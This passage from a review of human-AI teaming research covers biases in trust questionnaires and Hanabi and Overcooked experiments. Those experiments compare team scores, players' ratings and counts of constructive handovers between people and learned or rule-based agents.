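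| Rating (1 to 6) | Human partner | Rule-based agent | Learned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Teaming perception, all nine statements | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| The team as a whole | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| The partner's contribution | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| The respondent's own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

The two AI agents were more than one standard deviation apart on both main scores. The gap between the human partners and the rule-based agent was small for perceived cooperativity and not statistically significant for teaming perception.

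The students rated their own contribution about the same whoever they played with. Attig and colleagues suspect that the students saw themselves in a flattering light, but they also note that Hanabi gives players no way to opt out of cooperating, so the students may really have contributed equally each time. Leaving out the three statements about one's own contribution roughly doubles the gap in teaming perception between human partners and the rule-based agent, from 0.2 to 0.4 points. Attig and colleagues recommend reporting the three parts of the scale separately.

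The students may have given the learned agent low ratings because it played badly, rather than because they disliked learned behaviour. Agents that train with a single partner often play badly with anyone else. Attig and colleagues have not yet compared the ratings with scores or error rates, but they name this as a next step.

In the second study, 182 people checked the facts in encyclopaedia articles with four versions of a chatbot. One version only did what the user wanted, one added sources, one also simplified the text against the user's wishes, and one failed at the task while implying that it could correct spelling. In the third study, 133 electric-car drivers rated Tesla's trip planner. They completed only the cooperativity scale, because a route planner has too little agency to be a teammate. The scale's alpha was at least 0.90 for every partner in all three studies. However, the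 one-factor model fitted poorly for the chatbot that added sources, so an average score may not mean quite the same thing for every system.

Perceived cooperativity correlated at about 0.74 with perceived competence, 0.68 with how transparent and predictable people found the system, and 0.66 with how trustworthy they found it. A trust questionnaire would therefore capture much of perceived cooperativity, but not all of it. The true overlap may be smaller, because people filled in all the scales in one sitting, which Attig and colleagues warn can inflate correlations.

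### Agreeing with any statement

Some people tend to agree with whatever statements a questionnaire contains, perhaps because agreeing is polite or takes less thought. Psychologists call this acquiescence. In an American survey experiment, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser gave one group the statement that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and another group the opposite statement. Close to 60 per cent of each group agreed with the statement it was given.

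Reversed items can cancel this tendency. For example, two people may have the same attitude to an AI. The first rates "The system is reliable" 5 and "I am wary of the system" 3. After reversal, the 3 becomes 8 − 3 = 5, so the average is 5. The second person adds a point to every answer, giving 6 and 4. After reversal, the 4 stays at 8 − 4 = 4, so the average is again 5.

The cancellation is complete only if half the statements are negative. On the Trust in Automation scale, which has seven positive and five negative statements, the second person's score would still be (7 − 5)/12, or about 0.17 points, too high. The scale's short form and the Perceived Cooperativity Scale have only positive statements, so on those the score would be a full point too high. The cancellation also fails for people who would already have answered 7, since they cannot go higher, and for people who don't notice that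 a statement is negative.

This remedy conflicts with the advice to report trust and distrust separately. With separate scores, a respondent who tends to agree with any statement gets an extra point on both and looks like someone with strong reasons both to trust and to distrust the AI. Researchers could check for this by including pairs of opposite statements on an unrelated topic and seeing who agrees with both.

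### Pleasing the experimenter and being polite to the machine

Participants often guess what the researchers hope to find, and try to help. Nicola Dell and colleagues (2012), in *Yours Is Better!*, measured the effect in 450 interviews in Bangalore. People were about two and a half times as likely to prefer a piece of technology if they believed the interviewer had developed it, even when the alternative was identical. This rose to about five times when the interviewer was a foreigner who needed a translator.

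To reduce this bias, researchers can hide who built the system and have someone with no stake in it collect the ratings. Anonymous online questionnaires also help, since participants have nobody in front of them to please. But participants trying a new AI system can still easily guess that its makers want it to do well. When a study compares two systems, this generosity mostly cancels out, as do other biases that apply to both, unless participants can tell which system is the researchers' own.

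People may also be polite to the machine they are rating. In *Are People Polite to Computers?* (1999), Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney asked participants to work with a computer and then rate its performance. Participants who gave their ratings on the same computer were more positive than those who used a different computer or a paper form. Evelien Heyselaar repeated the experiment in *The CASA Theory No Longer Applies to Desktop Computers* (2023) and found no such politeness. She suggests that people may treat a technology socially only while it is new.

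That result may not carry over to chatbots, which converse far more like people than the computers in either experiment did. Until researchers know whether it does, it seems sensible to collect ratings on a separate form rather than through the chatbot. This removes the awkwardness of criticising the chatbot directly, but people can still rate it highly because it was friendly.

### Halo effects

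An overall impression can influence answers about specific qualities. Edward Thorndike named this the halo effect in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of a soldier's physique, intelligence and leadership correlated more closely than seemed plausible. In a trust questionnaire, a person annoyed by one bad move might also call the AI unpredictable and uncommunicative.

The Hanabi ratings partly fit the pattern of a halo effect. The learned agent averaged between 2.1 and 2.9 on all 15 statements that Attig and colleagues tried out for the cooperativity scale, from dependability to taking the initiative. This does not prove a halo effect, because an agent that plays badly may really be poor at all of these things. The students also made some distinctions between qualities. They rated human partners and the rule-based agent equally predictable, at 3.7, but rated the humans higher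 on every other statement.

Researchers can weaken the halo effect by asking about specific events or by collecting different ratings on different days. Prediction tests can replace ratings of predictability, but no equivalent test exists for whether the pair felt like a team.

### What people believe about the partner

Labelling a partner "human" or "AI" can change how people rate the same behaviour. In an online word-guessing experiment with 164 participants, people rated a partner as more likeable, intelligent and creative when they believed it was human than when they believed it was an AI. The teams did not differ in how often they won or how many turns they took.

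In their first study, Attig and colleagues told the students whether each partner was human or artificial after the two games but before the ratings, so the label could affect their answers but not how they played. The 0.4-point advantage for human partners may therefore come partly from the label. The gap was largest, at 0.8 points, for the partner's ability to detect difficulties on the way to the goal, which people might credit to a human without having seen it. The 1.3-point gap between the two agents is less open to this bias, because both were labeled "artificial".

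Labels sometimes favour robots. In *Trust*, a review of 33 experiments on trust in robots, Law and Scheutz (2019) describe one in which people preferred a robot for a dangerous task and a human for a menial one. They then reported more trust in whichever they had chosen, perhaps partly to justify the choice. Other cues can also affect reported trust. In another experiment in the review, participants found a robot with a male voice more trustworthy than one with a female voice, though a third experiment found no effect of the robot's gender.

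One remedy is to collect the ratings before revealing whether the partner was a human or an AI, although players may guess. Another is to have everyone play with the same AI and tell a random half that it is human, which measures the effect of the label but requires deception. Neither method measures how people would rate an AI in ordinary use, where they generally know that their partner is one.

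### Memory and single questions

People who rate a long interaction afterwards do not weigh every part of it equally. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues (1993) had participants hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. Another trial added 30 seconds during which the water became slightly less cold. Most participants chose to repeat the longer trial, although it contained more pain, apparently because it ended better. If people remember working with an AI in a similar way, a mistake in the last minute could reduce their trust more than the same mistake halfway through.

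A robot's first interaction can also affect how much people trust it. Law and Scheutz describe an experiment in which a robot that gave a wrong answer in its first interaction received lower trust ratings, and had its suggestions accepted less often, than one that started with a right answer.

Attig and colleagues recommend collecting ratings after each episode instead of once at the end. People then have less to remember, but the last event in each episode may still influence the rating too much. McGrath and colleagues point out, in discussing the 12-item scale, that frequent questions also interrupt the work and may change how people behave. Researchers can vary when the AI makes its mistakes, so that one system doesn't make them at the end of an episode more often than another.

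The quickest way to collect repeated ratings is to ask a single question, such as "How much do you trust the AI?", but a single answer is prone to chance error. If answers to two similar questions correlate at 0.5, half of the variation in each answer is noise. Averaging three answers reduces the noise to a quarter of the variation, and averaging twelve reduces it to 8 per cent.

A single question can also hide differences in what people mean by trust. Law and Scheutz distinguish trust in a robot's performance from trust in it as a social partner that is sincere and ethical. People might trust a robot to keep a nursing-home resident company but not to sort the resident's pills, and a single score can't record both judgments. Scharowski and colleagues advise against single questions, but they used one to check how risky people found the videos because they knew of no suitable questionnaire.

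Three questions are a reasonable compromise when trust is measured repeatedly. Asking separately about performance and honesty would reveal more than asking three questions that mean nearly the same thing. Adding questions does not reduce a bias that all the answers share.

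## Card-game experiments: similar scores, different trust

A low trust rating may reflect a bad partner or a biased answer, and a questionnaire alone can't show which. Game experiments help because researchers can compare every rating with a score. They have often used the cooperative card game Hanabi for this purpose.

In the two-player version, the team builds five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each correctly played card earns a point, so the maximum score is 25. Each player holds five cards facing outwards and sees only the partner's cards. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names one colour or number and points out all of the partner's cards that match it. The team starts with eight hints and gets one back for each discard. A third wrong play ends the game.

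Hints are so scarce that good players read more into them than they literally contain. Suppose a hint tells a player that four of their cards are red, when none of the four can be played yet. *An Intentional AI for Hanabi* (Eger, Martens and Alfaro Córdoba, 2017) points out that this hint carries a lot of information but is likely to mislead a person, who will assume that their partner wants them to play a red card. Cooperation therefore depends on each player working out what the other intends.

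Both players also share one score, so neither has a reason to suspect the other of pursuing a different goal. A player who distrusts the partner probably doubts its competence or finds its choices hard to understand.

### Two partners with similar scores

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) tested two of the strongest Hanabi agents of the time. They were SmartBot, which is rule-based, and Other-Play, a learned agent trained by reinforcement learning.

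Learned agents that practise with copies of themselves tend to develop private codes. One earlier agent averaged 24 points with copies of itself but only 3 with agents it had not trained with. Other-Play, which was trained to avoid such codes, averaged 22.5 points with agents it had not trained with. Siu and colleagues therefore expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to prefer it.

Each of the 29 participants played three games with each agent. The order varied, and nobody knew which agent they were playing with, so labels such as "rule-based" could not influence the ratings. The highest scorer won an extra $50 gift card, which gave players at least a small reason to want a good partner.

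Scores did not differ significantly between the two agents (p = 0.709). If the agents were equally good partners, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 71 per cent of the time. One agent could still have been the better partner, because Hanabi scores depend partly on the order of the cards, and a study with 29 players could easily miss a modest difference.

After all six games, the players compared the two agents directly. On average, they trusted SmartBot more, understood it better and found it more reliable. They also preferred playing with it and thought it was the better Hanabi player, although the two agents' scores were similar.

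The finding about trust comes from this final comparison. After every game, players had also rated the statement "I do not trust the agent", and Siu and colleagues found no significant effect of the agent on those answers. A direct comparison is more sensitive, because even someone who rates every partner highly has to choose between them. But it may also be more open to a halo effect, because the questions began with overall preference and went on to trust. Players who had just chosen SmartBot may have named it again to be consistent.

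MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where most of the team worked, wrote in an article that all 29 players clearly preferred SmartBot. The paper supports only the claim that they preferred it on average.

Some individual results are more striking than the averages. Three players reached 24 points in at least one game with Other-Play, and all three gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. Their totals over three games were as follows:

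| Player | Total with Other-Play (out of 75) | Total with SmartBot (out of 75) |
|---|---|---|
| Participant 6 | 57 | 28 |
| Participant 19 | 68 | 48 |
| Participant 20 | 70 | 35 |

Participant 20 played with Other-Play first, and scores generally rose over the session as people learned, so practice should have favoured SmartBot. But these three are not typical. The largest gap in the study was in the opposite direction, with one player scoring 57 points more with SmartBot.

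Players' ratings of how well the team was doing correlated weakly with the score (about 0.28). Their ratings of how well the agent was playing did not correlate significantly with it. This may be partly because it is hard to tell from a shared score which player earned it.

### Experts and novices

The dislike of Other-Play came mainly from experienced players. Siu and colleagues classed the 19 participants who rated their experience above 5 out of 7 as experts, and the other ten as novices. The two groups gave SmartBot similar ratings, but experts rated Other-Play more than one standard deviation lower than novices did on teamwork, on comfort and on how well the player and the agent understood each other.

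Siu and colleagues suggest that experts make decisions by recognising familiar situations, and that an unpredictable partner makes this knowledge less useful. In support, they note that experience was significantly correlated with the score in games with SmartBot but not with Other-Play. However, the two correlations were close, at about 0.25 and 0.19, so this is weak evidence that experience helped less with Other-Play.

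Experts may also be better at noticing mistakes. A novice might not realise that an agent has just discarded a card it had enough information to play. The difference between the groups could therefore mean either that Other-Play's choices were harder to understand or that they were worse in ways only experts could see. The classification also rests on self-ratings, which can be a poor guide to knowledge.

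Some players gave up on Other-Play. After it ignored several hints, one said, "At this point, I don't know what the point is." These players often reported a low mental workload because they had stopped trying to coordinate. On average, players reported no clear difference in workload between the agents, so workload ratings alone would not have shown that some players had given up.

### Eight agents and a larger sample

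Comparing two agents can't show which of their many differences matters, so the same research group ran a larger experiment with 241 players and eight agents, including one that moved at random. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) adds up the answers to six questions to get a teamwork rating from 0 to 35. One question was about trust and others were about understanding and predictability, so the rating is broader than trust and includes comprehensibility by design.

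The score that a person and an agent achieved together had a correlation of only 0.35 with the teamwork rating, or 0.20 without the random player. A random player gets low scores and low ratings, which strengthens the overall correlation but is little help in understanding how people judge agents that are trying to win. Among the other seven agents, the score accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings (0.20 squared). By the formula given earlier, the higher-scoring of two randomly picked games also has the higher rating about 56 per cent of the time.

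Part of this weakness may come from noise in the scores. Suppose that lasting differences between teams account for a third of the variation in single-game scores and half of the variation in ratings, and that unrelated chance effects account for the rest. Even if the lasting parts matched perfectly, the observed correlation would be

√(1/3 × 1/2) = 0.41

These shares are invented, but they show why a correlation of 0.20 doesn't mean that 96 per cent of a rating is unrelated to good cooperation. The correlation could also overstate the link, since a lucky deck may raise both the score and the player's mood even when the agents don't differ.

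Agents trained by Off-Belief Learning were among the best rated, so the 2021 result does not apply to all learned agents. In this method, an agent learns to interpret its partner's past moves as if a particular fixed player had made them. At the first level, that player moves at random. A random player's hints have almost no hidden meaning, so the agent learns to rely on their literal content. At each higher level, the agent interprets moves as if an agent from the level below had made them.

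This training leaves less room for private codes because the agents start interpreting hints from information that everyone can read. That may explain why people rated these agents highly, but the agents differed from the others in more than one way, and the experiment did not isolate the effect of readable hints.

Siu and colleagues also found that SmartBot and Other-Play received comparable ratings. The players' experience may explain why this differs from the 2021 result. About two-thirds of the 2021 players rated themselves as experts, and the novices rated the two agents similarly. In the follow-up, only 93 of the 241 players rated their familiarity with the game at 4 or higher. If mainly experts dislike Other-Play, a less experienced sample should show a smaller difference in ratings.

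The type of question may also matter. In 2021, players showed the clearest preference when asked to choose between the agents, while their ratings of individual games differed less consistently. The follow-up used a summed rating. The 2021 result could also have been partly chance, because the sample was small. Together, the two experiments support the claim that experienced players disliked one particular learned agent, even though it scored about as well as a rule-based one. This claim is narrower than the one usually drawn from the first experiment.

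### Mistakes that players can see

The follow-up also tested whether an agent's behaviour in games without people could predict how people would rate it. Several measures predicted the ratings better than the final score did: how varied the agent's actions were, how well it cooperated with other AI agents, and how often it made dominated moves.

In game theory, a move is dominated if another available move is at least as good whatever the hidden facts are, and better in some cases. Siu and colleagues counted two kinds of dominated move in Hanabi. The first is playing a card that the agent has enough information to know is unplayable, which uses up one of the team's three permitted mistakes, while discarding it would not. The second is discarding a card that the agent has enough information to know is playable, which gives up a certain point. This second kind is not always a mistake in practice,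 because a discard returns a hint and the partner may hold a copy of the card.

Both kinds are easy for the human partner to notice, because the person can see the agent's cards and remembers which hints the agent has received. One player in 2021 complained about Other-Play, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." Such a move would probably lower trust because it makes the player's hint look wasted.

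But dominated moves were too rare to explain the 2021 preference by themselves. SmartBot discarded known-playable cards more often than Other-Play (0.4 per cent of the time against 0.1 per cent), but played known-unplayable cards less often (0.8 per cent against 1.2 per cent). Even over a hundred turns, either difference would amount to less than one move. Other-Play may have made more such moves with people, whose play differs from that of its training partners, but these figures don't show that.

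The statistical evidence linking dominated moves to ratings is also limited, because each measure of agent behaviour has only eight values, one per agent, however many people play. With eight data points, a correlation must reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. More players make each agent's average rating more precise, but only more agents would show whether a pattern holds for agents in general.

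The ordinary agents also varied little in how often they discarded known-playable cards, from 0 to 0.5 per cent of the time. A rise of one percentage point is twice that range, so an estimate of its effect on ratings applies to agents much more careless than any ordinary agent in the study. The estimate probably depends heavily on the random player.

Siu and colleagues also acknowledge that floor effects, in which results bunch at the bottom of a scale, can hide differences between bad partners. They acknowledge too that their measures of agent behaviour were correlated. If an agent that makes more dominated moves also cooperates badly with other agents, a regression can't reliably show which of the two lowers its ratings.

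In the follow-up, players could press a button to mark an agent's move as questionable. Unlike a rating at the end of the game, this links each objection to a particular move. But players could press it for a clear mistake or for a good move that they did not understand. To separate the two, researchers would have to check whether the agent had a better option at each marked move.

### Hints that people misread

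An older experiment separates unclear hints from visible blunders more cleanly, although it includes no trust ratings. Eger and colleagues had people play with three agents that shared the same basic design. Outer gives hints that add information, whether or not the player can act on them. Intentional first decides what the player should do with each card. It then predicts how the player would respond to each possible hint and rejects any that would probably lead to an unwanted play or discard. Full does the same, and also interprets the player's hints as requests to play or discard.

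*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) tests whether a partner's choices in 2,040 of these games convey anything beyond the literal content of the hints. It first calculates the chance that a card will fail, using only the literal hints and the visible cards. For example, a player may know that a card is red or blue and numbered from 2 to 5. If the red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, only a red 2 or a blue 4 would fit. If eight unseen cards match the hints and three of them would fit, the literal chance of failure is 5/8, or 62.5 per cent.

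The convention gap is the average of these literal chances minus the actual failure rate. If the shuffle is fair and players have no outside information, the gap should be zero over many games when the partner's choice of hints conveys nothing beyond their literal content. In games between two people, the cards played had an average literal failure chance of 31 per cent, but only 5 per cent failed.

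With the three AI partners, people took similar literal risks but had very different results:

| AI partner | Average literal chance of failure | Actual failure rate | Failure rate when the person played a card straight after a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | 7.6% |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | 8.3% |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | 30.8% |

Outer's hints ruled out slightly more possibilities across the player's whole hand than the other two agents' hints did. But they pointed to playable cards 44 per cent of the time, compared with 57 and 59 per cent for the other agents. This made them less useful to people who expected a hint to suggest an action.

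Outer's hints seem to have been the main cause of the difference between Outer and Intentional, because the failure rate was high straight after them. Wrong plays by the agents do not explain it, since only six of their 7,612 plays involved a card that could have failed given what the agent knew. The agents also chose their discards differently, and some of Outer's may have looked careless.

Two participants supplied more than half of the human plays, but the difference between Outer and the other agents remained when Fukushima and colleagues excluded those two people. It also appeared among people who had played with both kinds of agent, so player skill alone does not explain it.

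These games also show how much Hanabi scores depend on play that a partner can understand. Under the official rule that a third mistake reduces the score to zero, teams averaged 12.1 points with Intentional and 2.9 with Outer. In a task that needs less communication, such as sorting separate piles of documents, an AI could be just as hard to understand without making the result much worse.

How far human-AI teams appear to fall behind also depends on how heavily the objective score penalizes failure. Under the official rule, human-AI teams across all three agents scored 3.5 points less than pairs of rule-based agents did in a separate set of simulated games. The difference disappeared if teams kept the points they had earned before the third mistake.

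### What low trust reveals here

If unclear hints do so much harm in Hanabi, the similar scores in 2021 need an explanation. Other-Play may have made up for confusing hints by managing its own cards well, or its human partners may have adapted to it. Siu and colleagues note that some agents of this type use a colour hint to tell the partner to discard their fifth card. A person would be very unlikely to guess this, but might learn it after several games. Most of Other-Play's hints may also have been clear enough, and a few odd moves may have caused most of the loss of trust.

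The players who scored highly with Other-Play are the best evidence that trust can be low even without serious blunders. A team may make harmless mistakes and still score 70 out of 75 over three games, but it could hardly do so if one partner blundered badly and often. For these players, the effort of making sense of Other-Play seems a more likely reason for their preference than blunders. But there were only a few of them, and the study did not test this explanation directly.

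For the group as a whole, blunders remain a serious alternative explanation. MIT Lincoln Laboratory reports that one player called SmartBot "dumb but workable" and said that Other-Play understood the rules but gave bad hints and made bad plays. The player could have been describing real blunders or good moves whose purpose was hidden, since people judge a move by what they think it was for. The same uncertainty affects the Hanabi ratings that Attig and colleagues collected.

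The Hanabi studies therefore support treating low trust as a reason to look for incomprehensible choices, but not as proof that they exist. A simple next step would be to repeat the experiment with Outer and Intentional and ask players about trust. Both agents almost never make risky plays, so such plays would be unlikely to explain a large difference in trust. Researchers would still need to give both agents the same rule for discarding.

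Ross Allen, one of the researchers behind the 2021 study, has suggested another test, in which the agent explains its strange moves after the game. He expects people would then trust it more, even though its decisions had not changed. If people distrusted the agent because they misunderstood its good moves, explaining those moves should raise trust. But a plausible explanation might also raise trust in an agent that had made a mistake. The experiment would therefore need to include explanations of real blunders, to check that trust rises only when the moves were good.

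## Video-game experiments: cooperation that neither scores nor ratings show

In Hanabi, neither player can do well without the other's hints, so bad cooperation usually lowers the score. In many other tasks, one partner can do the other's share and the result looks the same. Researchers often study this kind of teamwork with a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen.

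To make a soup, the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving station. Each cook can hold only one thing at a time. Both get the same reward for every soup, so an AI that stands still while a person does all the work earns as much as the person.

### Kitchens that require cooperation and kitchens that don't

How much the cooks need each other depends on the layout of the kitchen. *Resonating Minds* (2021) describes five layouts that demand increasing coordination. In the easiest, the cooks work in separate areas with two shared pots between them, and either could make all the soup alone. In the hardest, Forced Coordination, one cook can reach only the ingredients and the other only the pots, so they have to pass everything across a counter. Another common layout, Counter Circuit, has a long counter in the middle, and a cook can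 either carry onions around it or put them on it for the partner to pick up on the other side.

Even when both cooks are busy, the score doesn't show who does what. In an experiment in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people who played with an AI tended to deliver the dishes themselves instead of putting onions in the pot, but this made no visible difference to the team's performance. The score can also reflect the AI's speed more than its teamwork. For this reason, *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024) made both cooks move at the same time and used only kitchens where working together scores higher than working alone.

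### Counting useful handovers

Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, proposed measuring cooperation directly from the record of a game. Their method looks for actions by one player that make the other player's actions possible. It has four steps:

1. Describe each moment of the game as a list of facts, such as "the counter is empty" or "the soup is ready".
2. Describe each action by its preconditions (the facts that must be true before a player can do it) and its effects (the facts that it makes true).
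3. Find pairs of actions in which an effect of one player's action satisfies a precondition of a later action by the other player. In symbols, action *a* by one player and action *b* by the other form a pair if add(*a*) ⊆ pre(*b*), where add means the facts that an action makes true and pre means its preconditions.
4. Follow the object involved to see whether the pair was useful.

Biswas and colleagues call each pair an interdependence, which in this game is usually a handover. A handover is constructive if the object ends up as part of the goal, such as a delivered soup, and does not go round in a loop. A loop occurs if the giver later gets the object back in the same state, or if the receiver had already held it in that state.

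For example, a person in Counter Circuit puts an onion on the middle counter. This makes the fact "onion on counter" true, which is a precondition for picking the onion up. If the AI picks it up and cooks it, and the team delivers the soup, the handover is constructive. The handover doesn't count as constructive if the AI puts the onion back and the person takes it again, or if the onion ends up in a soup that nobody serves.

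The method also records handovers that one player starts and the other never completes, such as when a person puts an onion on the counter and the AI leaves it there. To apply the method elsewhere, researchers have to write a new list of facts and actions. Biswas and colleagues sketch one for a rescue team, in which a nurse can treat a victim in 20 time steps instead of 100 once a firefighter has put out a fire.

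### How learned agents cooperated with people

Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 students, used five in a pilot and kept 31 for the final sample. Most had never played Overcooked. The students played the Forced Coordination layout, which requires cooperation, and the Counter Circuit layout, where it is optional.

Their partners came from four training methods, known as COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP. All four first create a varied group of artificial partners and then train an agent to earn as much reward as possible with them. They differ mainly in how they make the partners varied. The averages with human partners were as follows:

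| Agent | Reward, cooperation optional | Constructive handovers | Human-started handovers not taken up | Reward, cooperation required | Constructive handovers | Human-started handovers not taken up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
| FCP | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

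Where cooperation was optional, teams made only one or two constructive handovers on average, and the agents did not take up 70 to 98 per cent of the handovers that people started. The correlation between reward and constructive handovers was only 0.19, compared with 0.81 where the task required cooperation. Biswas and colleagues conclude that reward is a reasonable proxy for cooperation when the task requires it, but not when one player can do the work alone.

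The high correlation follows almost entirely from the layout. In Forced Coordination, three onions and a dish have to cross the counter for every soup, which makes four constructive handovers. A soup normally earns 20 points, so each handover should correspond to 5 points. The averages in the table are close to this, at 5.0 to 5.1 points per handover for all four agents. Individual games must have varied more, since the correlation was not 1. But a high score in this kitchen implies many handovers whether or not the partners understand each other well.

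The weak correlation in Counter Circuit is more informative, because teams could score there with or without cooperating. COLE's teams earned the equivalent of nearly four soups, with about one constructive handover for every two soups. Someone who saw only the score might have overestimated how much they cooperated.

The figures for handovers that the agents did not pick up are harder to interpret. Biswas and colleagues treat an object on the counter as an attempt to cooperate, but a cook who is holding an onion and needs a dish has to put the onion down somewhere. Even in Forced Coordination, where the agents could not make soup without the person's onions and dishes, they left about 40 per cent of the objects on the counter. Some of these were probably spares or arrived too late to use. The gap between the two kitchens still suggests that the agents missed real attempts to cooperate, but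 70 to 98 per cent probably overstates how often.

### What the players reported

After each round, the players rated six statements about the teamwork from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). None mentioned trust. In Counter Circuit, the average rating was 3.33 for "My partner responded to my attempts to work with them" and 3.31 for "My partner attempted to work with me". Both were significantly above the neutral 3.

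Biswas and colleagues see this as a weakness of self-reports, because players felt that their partners were cooperating although the record showed few constructive handovers. But the average rating was only 3.3 on a five-point scale, where 3 is neutral. The reported test statistics imply a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so many ratings must have been below neutral. All six statements were also positive, so a mild tendency to agree with any statement could produce that average.

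The significance tests also overstate the evidence. They treat 169 ratings as independent, but the ratings came from a few dozen people who each rated several rounds, so someone who rates every partner generously counts several times.

The ratings did reflect cooperation to some extent. The 24 players with ratings from both kitchens rated their partners as more responsive, on average, in Forced Coordination, which also had many more recorded handovers. A stronger test would be to check whether the same player gives higher ratings after rounds with more constructive handovers in the same kitchen. Biswas and colleagues collected ratings and handover data for every round, but they report only average ratings.

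Players may also have noticed cooperation that the method leaves out. If two cooks each make soup in their own half of the kitchen and keep out of each other's way, they have divided the work sensibly without passing each other anything. Researchers call this pooled interdependence, and Biswas and colleagues deliberately excluded it. A player who agreed that "my partner and I worked together" after such a round may have been right.

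Researchers who test new Overcooked agents still ask players for ratings. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) asked about trust, fluency, coordination and satisfaction after every game. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people rated whether each agent adapted to them, acted consistently, got in their way and frustrated them. The answers about getting in the way are especially useful because researchers can compare them with recorded collisions. Players in *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) filled in one questionnaire about each AI partner after playing in three different kitchens, so their answers can't show whether a partner seemed more cooperative in one kitchen than in another.

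### When working separately makes sense

A team can work well with few handovers. Two cooks who each make their own soup may serve more than two who wait for each other, which would make the first pair the better team if the goal is to serve soup.

The results from games without people support this objection. When each agent played Counter Circuit with a copy of itself, COLE and HSP both earned 120 points, although COLE made 10.2 constructive handovers and HSP made 1.8. When the agents played with a program that imitates human players, the teams with fewer constructive handovers scored higher. HSP earned 160 points with 4.5 handovers and MEP earned 140 with 1.1, while COLE earned 100 with 7.5 and FCP earned 100 with 6.0. These results give no sign that handovers raise the score, though four agents are too few to establish that they lower it.

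Whether passing onions is efficient also depends on the partner. Suppose that carrying an onion round the counter takes a person 12 seconds. Putting it on the counter takes 4 seconds, and the partner needs another 4 to move it to the pot. If the partner ignores the onion, the person has wasted 4 seconds and still has to spend 12. When the partner picks up a share *q* of the onions, the average cost of passing one is

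8*q* + 16(1 − *q*) = 16 − 8*q* seconds

Passing an onion is faster than carrying it only if *q* is above one half. The agents in Counter Circuit took up 2 to 30 per cent of the handovers that people started, so with these invented times a sensible person would stop passing onions. Working separately would then be efficient, but only because the agent was bad at working together.

The same problem can arise in training. An agent that practises with partners who rarely pick up onions has little reason to pass them, so neither learns to cooperate. Biswas and colleagues call this a shadowed equilibrium, in which agents settle on working alone because they try the cooperative strategy too rarely to benefit from it.

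One test paired each agent with a simple program that always put onions on the middle counter. HSP and FCP took none of the onions and earned no points. Efficiency can't explain this failure, because an agent that had good reasons to work alone should at least have made some soup by itself. COLE and MEP earned 36 and 43 points, but did not complete 89 and 76 per cent of the handovers that the program started.

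Biswas and colleagues also retrained agents with an extra reward for cooperation:

new reward = task reward + 0.3 × constructive handovers

With three of the training methods, agents learned to cooperate more, making more constructive handovers, but their task reward stayed about the same. The retrained agents did not play with people, who might have benefited more from a partner that picked up their onions. The rule against loops stops an agent from earning the handover bonus by passing one onion back and forth, but the agent could still earn it by sending an onion across the counter when taking it straight to the pot would be quicker.

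The data therefore can't show how much low interdependence harmed the human teams. To find out, researchers could give people two agents that cook equally well alone, only one of which reliably accepts handovers. If people scored more with that agent, they had been losing points by working separately. If scores were equal but people preferred it, the benefit would be in the experience of working together, which only ratings or choices would show.

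### What ratings reveal that scores miss

An earlier set of experiments compared how well scores and ratings predict which agents people want to play with. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) used a game called Coins, in which two players of different colours collect coins in a small room. A player gains one point for taking any coin, but the other player loses two points if the coin is their colour. Unlike the cooks in Overcooked, the players have separate scores and can gain by harming each other.

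McKee and colleagues trained two agents to increase only their own points and two to increase both players' points. They made one agent of each kind clumsy by replacing half of its moves with random ones. After each game, participants rated how warm and well-intentioned the agent seemed, which made up a warmth score, and how competent and intelligent it seemed, which made up a competence score.

In the first study, 101 people played with all four agents and compared them in pairs. The points participants earned with each agent explained about 36 per cent of the variation in their preferences, while their ratings of the agents' warmth and competence explained about 44 per cent. In a second study, with 99 people and a version of the game in which nobody could lose points, the ratings had a larger advantage over points in explaining preferences.

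Stating a preference on a questionnaire has no consequences, so the third study gave people a real choice. Each of 301 participants played one game with one agent, rated it, and then chose whether to play the next game with the same agent or alone. Ratings predicted this choice better than the participant's score did, with a fit of 0.24 versus 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each step up in rated warmth roughly doubled the odds that the person would play with the agent again. Rated competence made no clear difference.

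Among agents rated equally warm, people in the first two studies even preferred those that seemed less competent. McKee and colleagues had not expected this. It may happen only in games with competing interests, where a skilful selfish partner does more damage than a clumsy one. One participant wrote, "I felt anger and hatred towards this green character." Competence should matter more in a kitchen game where both cooks share every reward.

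These studies did not ask about trust, but they support the use of ratings because the ratings predicted what people did next, which questionnaires alone could not have shown. The link is probably somewhat inflated, since participants in the third study made their choice soon after rating the agent and may have wanted to act consistently with their answers.

In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) studied whether people's control over their partner also affects ratings. They trained Overcooked agents with settings for delivering dishes and putting onions in the pot. Players could set each one to encourage the behaviour, discourage it, or stay neutral.

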